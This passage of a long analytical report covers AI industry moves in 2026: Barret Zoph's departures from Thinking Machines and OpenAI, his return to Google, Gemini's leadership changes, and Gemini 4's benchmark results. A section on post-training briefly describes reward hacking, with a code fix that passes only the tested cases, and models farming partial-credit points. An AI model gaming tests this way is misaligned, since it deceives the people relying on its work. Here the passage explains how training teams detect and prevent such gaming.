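Zoph later worked on mixture-of-experts models. He wrote *Switch Transformers* (2021) with William Fedus and Noam Shazeer, and Dean and Shazeer were among his co-authors on a 2022 paper about making such models more stable. Three of the people he had worked with at Google had left by the time he returned.

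Zoph joined OpenAI about three months before it released ChatGPT. According to IT之家, he worked on the chatbot, managed the post-training team day to day and helped turn OpenAI's basic models into products. Google cited this experience when it hired him. The Next Web described his work as mostly architecture search and large-scale training, which fits his years at Google much better than his years at OpenAI.

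### The dispute at Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati left OpenAI in September 2024, and Zoph joined her to found Thinking Machines Lab. The start-up raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of about $12 billion, and by the end of the year it was discussing a new round at a $50 billion valuation. Its only product was Tinker, a tool that helps developers adapt openly available models to particular tasks, according to Kahn and Goldman (2026) in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*.

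On Wednesday 14 January 2026, Murati told a company-wide meeting that she had fired Zoph for poor performance and for speaking with competitors, a person familiar with the matter told The Information. During the meeting, Luke Metz, another co-founder, and Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team, separately posted in the company's chat that they were quitting. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products and business as chief executive of applications, announced the same day that all three were returning to OpenAI.

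The two sides disagree about why Zoph lost his job. The Independent (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, described a tense meeting two days before the dismissal. Zoph and two others argued that he should have more power to make decisions, and Murati responded by asking why he had not been doing his job in recent months. *Google hires Thinking Machines co-founder Barret Zoph as a VP of research* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that she later told staff he had "a history of performance, conduct and trust issues".

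Zoph told the Journal that the company fired him "only after it learned I would be leaving". He said it had never given him poor performance or unethical conduct as a reason, and called any suggestion otherwise "false and defamatory". The Journal's sources said he had moved to a technical role with fewer responsibilities in July 2025. Zoph replied that managers commonly return to hands-on work, and he had done so for two months and contributed to several projects.

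Simo supported his account of the timing in a memo to OpenAI's staff, The Information reported. She wrote that Zoph had told Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving, and that Murati fired him on Wednesday. She added that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns about him.

Both accounts describe a confrontation on the Monday and a dismissal on the Wednesday. Simo said publicly that the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks", which supports both Zoph's claim that he was already on his way out and Murati's complaint that he had been talking to a competitor. Looking for another job is normal, but a technology chief's talks with a rival are more serious for a start-up that is trying to raise money. None of this shows whether Zoph had been performing badly, and Simo had an obvious interest in defending someone she had just hired.

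Metz and Schoenholz may have had their own reasons for leaving. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with people at Thinking Machines told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had more to do with money than anything else, and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". The researcher described earlier frustration with the start-up's unclear product plans, but said the company had recently dealt with the problem. The researcher also suspected that Simo wanted to disrupt Murati's fundraising, since investors dislike seeing founders leave. This is speculation, though several investors did tell The Information that the announcement had surprised them.

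### Five months at OpenAI

At OpenAI, Metz and Schoenholz reported to Zoph, and Zoph reported to Simo instead of to Mark Chen, the head of research. Kahn and Goldman thought this might mean the three wanted to build products. Soon afterwards, OpenAI put Zoph in charge of sales to businesses. *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months* (Field, 2026) called this a significant role because the company had promised to drop "side quests" and focus on its main sources of revenue before its planned stock market listing. Drecksler wrote that Zoph's job was to sell Codex, OpenAI's coding tools.

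Zoph left OpenAI in June. The company confirmed his departure to Field, and he posted a goodbye message in its chat, but neither gave a reason. Axios called the departure "unexplained", and it was still unexplained when he joined Google about ten weeks later.

Zoph may have wanted to return to research, since he took a research job next. The hope of making money from a listing drew some Google researchers to OpenAI, but it is a poor explanation for his leaving before the company listed. Three other OpenAI executives announced their departures in April, including the head of its Sora video app (Fortune, 2026), and Simo stepped down in early July. There is no evidence that her decision was related to Zoph's.

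### What a head of post-training decides

Google was behind its rivals in coding, and much of a model's skill as a coding agent comes from post-training. The person in charge of post-training has to decide which tasks the model practises on, how to score its attempts and what to reward. If a laboratory wants its model to fix bugs in real software, for example, that person has to choose which bugs it practises on and how to judge its fixes.

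The team first collects old bugs, along with the code as it was before a programmer fixed them. In one, an online shop charges the wrong total when a customer uses two discount codes. The team makes an isolated copy of the shop's software in which the model can open and edit files and run the program. The team does the same for thousands of other bugs.

The head of post-training decides how many tasks to include from each kind of programming and how difficult they should be. If the model attempts the discount problem 16 times and all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed equally well, the training has no better attempt to reinforce. The most useful tasks are therefore those the model solves some of the time.

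Next the team needs a way to score the attempts. The simplest is to run the shop's existing tests, which four of the 16 attempts pass. But one of the four returns the correct totals only for the two shopping baskets used in the tests and leaves the fault in place for every other basket. Rewarding it would teach the model to cheat, a problem known as reward hacking. The team adds hidden tests with different baskets, and this attempt fails them.

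Three real repairs remain. Two are tidy, but the third also rewrites 900 lines of code unrelated to the fault. The tests can't detect this, so the team uses a second model to judge how much unnecessary work each repair contains.

The head then decides how much each quality is worth. If a working repair earns one point and loses up to 0.3 for needless changes, the two tidy repairs score 1, the messy one scores 0.7 and the 13 failures score zero. The model learns to prefer tidy repairs, but also that a messy repair is better than none. If the deduction could reach 1.5 points, the messy repair might score below zero, and the model would score higher by leaving the fault alone.

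Longer jobs are harder to score. An agent that builds a new feature may take hundreds of steps and receive a single score at the end, so it is hard to tell which steps helped. The team can award partial points for progress such as finding the right file, but the model may then learn to collect those points without finishing the job. Long attempts also use a lot of computing power. If each takes an hour on one machine, making 16 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks takes 160,000 machine-hours. Teams at Google compete for processors, so a poor choice of tasks wastes computing time that other teams could have used.

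Finally, the team has to balance the model's skills. Heavy training on code can make a model worse at conversation, so the team compares many versions before recommending one for release. Google's late change to Gemini 3.5 Pro's training data had shown how hard such adjustments can be. Someone with good judgement about tasks and rewards could save months of this work. But the method relies on the model succeeding occasionally, and if earlier training left it too weak to repair any of the faults, better scoring will not help much.

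### Who took over the technical leadership of Gemini

Google did not present Zoph as a successor to Dean, Vinyals or Shazeer, Gemini's three technical co-leads. Pichai and Hassabis had put Koray Kavukcuoglu in charge of the models without naming new co-leads.

Kavukcuoglu took over the authority of all three. The change was smaller than it looked because, as Cai reported, he was already running Gemini's development. It gave the team one person who could settle disputes between its projects.

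Kavukcuoglu can hardly have taken over all of the co-leads' technical work, however. Someone has to examine the results of small experiments and decide which ideas to use in a large training run. He had many other responsibilities, so he must have delegated many of these decisions. Hassabis's memo mentioned other "leads" working with Kavukcuoglu on the models, but Google did not say who had taken over which parts of the co-leads' work. Zoph may have become one of these leads.

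Google was also changing what the existing staff worked on. One engineer told Nolan that coding was now in "big focus" inside the laboratory, and that Google usually responds to poor performance with "a huge reorg", redistributing computing power and changing priorities. Moving experienced people onto coding may help sooner than recruiting, because they already know Google's systems. But it interrupts their other projects, and researchers who dislike the new work may leave.

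Many less prominent people were joining too. Zeki Data estimated that there were about two hires for each departure in the third quarter, but it did not name the other recruits or say how experienced they were.

### Bonuses for those who stayed

The engineer who described the reorganisations also told Nolan that Google was giving some staff big retention and equity bonuses. An earlier round of higher pay came while Meta was making aggressive offers to AI researchers. The account comes from one anonymous person, and Google has not published the amounts, the conditions or the number of recipients.

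A retention bonus usually depends on the employee staying until a certain date. Suppose a researcher is due $3 million in Alphabet shares over the next three years, and a rival offers $6 million over the same period. Google can match the offer by promising another $3 million in shares, also in instalments.

But researchers also like to be paid quickly. Kahn and Goldman reported in January that Google and Meta had offered some AI researchers large share packages that they could turn into cash unusually soon, sometimes within months. This makes an offer more attractive than shares in a start-up that may fail. It also gives the people who accept it less reason to stay, because once they have received their shares they can resign without losing them.

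Employees told Nolan that the bonuses had not made up for burnout, which is believable because the bonuses didn't shorten a 60-hour week. They may still have kept some people who would otherwise have left, but the departures alone cannot show how many. The bonuses were least likely to keep someone like Dean, who was already rich and wanted to start a company.

Google has not disclosed Zoph's pay. The Next Web wrote that packages at his level reportedly run to tens of millions of dollars. It also said his return showed that Google could attract people back, which was "not obviously true two years ago". But Google had brought Shazeer back exactly two years earlier, through the Character.AI deal. Zoph had no company whose technology Google would need to license, and he had already left OpenAI, so he probably cost much less to hire than Shazeer.

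### Experience gained and lost

Zoph's experience matches one of Google's most urgent needs. Coding agents depend heavily on reinforcement learning, and SemiAnalysis had reported that Gemini had lost many of its specialists in it. Zoph had run post-training at OpenAI while ChatGPT was becoming the world's most popular chatbot. His months in sales may also help, because he has heard from businesses what they want from a coding agent, and the people who train Google's models may hear too little from customers.

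But he had last run post-training at a leading laboratory nearly two years earlier. When he left OpenAI in September 2024, the company had only just released its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and coding agents were far less capable than in 2026. He kept working on AI at Thinking Machines, and Tinker is a tool for post-training, but the start-up had not released a large model of its own by the time he left. He had also never worked on Gemini, which Google began after he left Google, so he would have to learn its code and get to know its staff.

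Zoph's skills were mostly different from those Google had lost. Dean and Vinyals alone had spent 40 years at the company between them. According to a report published by Euronext, Vinyals and Le's 2014 paper with Ilya Sutskever helped establish that training on much more data would greatly improve AI systems. Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat knew how to run such training across huge numbers of machines, and Shazeer had helped develop the designs that make large models affordable to use. These skills contributed to Gemini's low cost, which Google's leaders had promoted more than its ability at their May conference. Zoph's papers on mixture of experts overlap with Shazeer's work, but he has no comparable record in building computer systems. His arrival did partly replace Vinyals's expertise in reinforcement learning, which Google had lost three weeks before.

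Metz and Schoenholz had moved to OpenAI with Zoph in January, but the announcement of his return to Google did not mention anyone coming with him.

The departures could have come at a worse time for Google. Google had begun the first stage of training Gemini 4 by July, while Dean and Vinyals were still there, so they could have contributed to early decisions about its design. Post-training comes later, and Zoph arrived early enough to work on it. If losing the co-leads' knowledge of how to design and train very large models hurts Google, the effects may be clearer in the models after Gemini 4.

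## September to December 2026: Gemini 4 and later moves

At the start of September, Google DeepMind still had no flagship newer than February's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 3 September, Shao reported that the company's best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several test results into one score. Meta had just released Muse Spark 1.3, which ranked above every Google model, and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote "gemini who?" on X.

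### The release of Gemini 4

On 23 September Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had led the laboratory for seven weeks, told a conference that Gemini 4 was close to release (The Information, *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*). He gave no exact date but confirmed that the model was in post-training and might come out well before the end of the year (Golberg, 2026, *Gemini 4 arrive bien plus tôt que prévu*). A week later Google announced the first version, Gemini 4 Argon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented in *Gemini 4 Argon* as a model for coding, office work and defence against cyberattacks.

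Only a small group of cybersecurity specialists could use Argon at first, and Google put it through the US government's voluntary pre-release process. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in a second post titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Consumers apparently needed a paid subscription.

Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Sundar Pichai had promised for June, never came out. SemiAnalysis had written in August that Google had quietly cancelled the model, and Google had replied that it was still testing it. Google may well have been testing it then, but SemiAnalysis was right about the outcome.

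Google followed Argon with several other versions of Gemini 4:

| Model | Announced | First users | Intelligence Index at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | Selected partners, then the public from 13 October | 53 (older version of the index) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | Selected users | 59, first place |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | The public | 61, third place |

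Neon, which came out shortly after Gemini 4 Hydrogen, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Google was releasing models even faster than the nearly monthly schedule Pichai had described in July. The Chinese commentator 划重点KeyPoints had warned that such a schedule would favour small improvements. Neon scored only one point more than Carbon, which fits that warning, but Carbon had scored nine points more than Argon despite coming out only four weeks later.

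### What the indexes measure

Artificial Analysis updated its Intelligence Index to version 5 on 27 October, the day before Google announced Carbon. The new version combines nine tests (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning each count for a quarter of the score. About 60% of the index depends on questions or answers that the test designers keep private so that developers cannot train models on them.

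In FrontierCode 2.0, the coding test with the most weight, an agent attempts 132 tasks in real open-source software. It succeeds at a task if the software's maintainers would accept its changes. The test counts for 15% of the index, so a model that completed nine more tasks and otherwise scored the same would gain about one point. In October, Carbon led the next model by one point.

The firm's separate Coding Agent Index measures a model together with the tool programmers use it in, such as Google's Antigravity or Anthropic's Claude Code. Its tests include fixing software, working in the command line and answering questions about code. A good tool can raise the score, so the index reflects what a customer would experience more than the model's ability alone.

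On the old version of the index, Argon scored 53, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) declared Google one of the top three laboratories again. On version 5, GPT-6 Astra scored 57 and Argon scored 50, which put Argon behind five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Version 5 added tests of coding and scientific work and dropped three older tests, and Argon presumably did less well on the new selection.

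Argon could look equal to GPT-6 Astra on one set of tests and clearly worse on another, so people doing different work could easily have reached different conclusions about it. This may help explain a disagreement inside Google. Bloomberg reported on the day of the announcement that some employees had found Argon's performance lacking in internal tests, according to Mills. Google told Bloomberg this was inaccurate. Tulsee Doshi, who leads Gemini products at Google DeepMind, said many employees relied on Argon for their hardest coding and research problems.

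### First place in October, third in November

Carbon put Google at the top of the index with a score of 59, one point ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of GPT-6 Astra. It had the best result on four of the nine tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Google had last been first in April, when Gemini 3.1 Pro tied with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 虎嗅网's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026).

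Carbon also came second on the Coding Agent Index, with 59 points to Opus 5.5's 62. Artificial Analysis thought this stood out because Google had usually done badly in that area. But developers complained that Carbon produced text two to four times more slowly and took more than twice as long on some finance and tax tasks, 虎嗅网 reported.

Anthropic and OpenAI overtook it in November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place with a score five points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, as Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported. Neon came out the next day and took third. The leading models then compared as follows:

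| Model | Developer | Intelligence Index | Coding Agent Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 | 58 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | About 62 | No higher than GPT-6 Astra |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 61 | 59 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 59 | 58 |

Carbon and Opus 5.5 both score four points lower at coding here than in October, probably because Artificial Analysis changed the tests or the scoring. Neon's 59 is therefore better than Carbon's 59 from October. Neon put Google level with Anthropic's best public models at coding, and probably ahead of OpenAI's, because Carbon had already beaten GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra was no better than GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis also found that Neon cost $6.86 per coding task, compared with $12.61 for Opus 5.5 and $15.47 for Fable 5.2.

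In August, Semafor had reported that Google was about six months behind in coding. Three months later there was almost no gap on this index, although Google was still four points behind Anthropic in overall ability.

Google did best at getting its models to decline questions they could not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model answers a factual question wrongly instead of declining to answer. The rate was 4% for Argon and 11% for Carbon, compared with 50% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, up from 48% for Argon. Some of that gain may have come from answering more often, which would also explain why it made more mistakes.

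Results on other tests of agents were mixed. Argon came first on AutomationBench-AA, a test of office work, with 78%. On AA-Briefcase, which also tests office work and has three times as much weight in the index, Carbon did considerably better than Argon but trailed models from xAI, Meta and the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. Neon did better than Carbon, and its work was the best presented of any model tested.

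### Who deserves the credit

These results came too soon after August to be the work of a new team alone. Lundy reports in *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* that in July Gemini 4 was already in pre-training, the first stage of training. A laboratory has to choose a model's size, its basic design and most of its training data before that stage begins. Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals and Noam Shazeer could all have influenced those choices, though Google has not disclosed who made them.

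Most of Gemini 4's post-training must have taken place after Dean and Vinyals left on 5 August, since the model was still in pre-training in late July. It was in post-training by 23 September. A week later Doshi said that employees had been trying Argon out "in recent weeks", so a usable version probably existed by the middle of September.

Barret Zoph had little time to affect Argon, because he announced his move to Google five weeks before the company unveiled the model. He could have suggested changes to the last rounds of training, but he probably could not have prepared many new practice tasks. He had nine weeks before Carbon and twelve before Neon, which was enough time to influence both, but Google has not said what he worked on.

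How much credit the departed co-leads deserve for Carbon depends partly on whether Google built it from the same pre-trained model as Argon. If it did, the nine-point gain came from later training, after they had gone. The two models have the same standard price and cost almost the same per task, which is weak evidence that they are closely related. The complaints about Carbon's speed are evidence against this, though a shortage of processors at launch could also have made it slow. If Carbon is a separate model, Google probably planned it during the summer, and the co-leads may have helped design it too.

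According to Artificial Analysis, Argon completed 57% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well agents use a computer's command line, compared with 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers teach much of this ability in post-training, along with the habit of declining to answer instead of guessing. So the team that remained after 5 August probably deserves much of the credit for Google's recovery at coding and agent work, even if the departed co-leads helped design the underlying model.

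But that team was not really new, since Kavukcuoglu was already running Gemini's development before August and Google had formed its coding strike team by April. The simplest explanation for the autumn's results is that Google recognised its weakness in the spring, moved people and computing power to fix it, and saw the benefits about six months later. If so, Kavukcuoglu shares responsibility for the failure of Gemini 3.5 Pro as well as the success of Gemini 4.

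Eleven weeks after SemiAnalysis wrote that Google's odds of having the best model again had "dropped to zero", Google had the best public score on a leading index, though only by one point and for a few weeks. The results contradict that prediction and are hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's claim that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory.

The departures may still have hurt Google. With Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals, Google might have finished Gemini 4 sooner, or Carbon might have had a larger lead. The success of rival models in November cannot be attributed to the people hired from Google either. Shazeer announced his move to OpenAI five months before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, and John Jumper announced his to Anthropic at about the same time as Shazeer. Both could have contributed to their new employers' models, but the timing limits how much of the basic design could have been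 theirs.

Alphabet's share price is also a poor guide to the laboratory's performance. It fell more than 10% at one point in after-hours trading on 28 October, the day Carbon reached first place. That was a bigger fall than those in June and August that commentators linked to departing researchers. Alphabet had just reported advertising revenue about $1.4 billion below expectations. 虎嗅网 reported that its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, the second negative quarter in a row. Investors evidently cared more about these figures than about a one-point lead on an index.

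### The leaders and the staff

In the autumn, Kavukcuoglu became the public face of Gemini as well as its manager. Demis Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai had all signed the Gemini 3 announcement in November 2025, but Kavukcuoglu alone signed both Argon announcements. This fits the division of work that Pichai and Hassabis described in August, though it is little evidence of how much advice Hassabis still gave in private.

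Google is trying to make its best models cheap and fast enough for a billion people to use. According to 虎嗅网, it is developing a distilled version of Carbon, a smaller model trained to imitate the original. This is a step towards the more commercial Gemini that Google Cloud's leaders wanted from Kavukcuoglu.

It is unclear whether researchers left faster or more slowly after August, because Zeki Data's estimates stop that month, before Google released Gemini 4. Discovery Loop may have recruited some of its founders' former colleagues, but it has not named its new employees. Some demoralised staff might have stayed at Google because of a better model, though that would have mattered less to those who wanted pre-IPO equity or a company of their own.

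It is also unclear whether Google and the union organisers in London have settled their dispute over whom the union would represent. Gemini 4's success does not resolve the staff's objection to the Pentagon agreement, and a more capable model may make its military use a more pressing concern.
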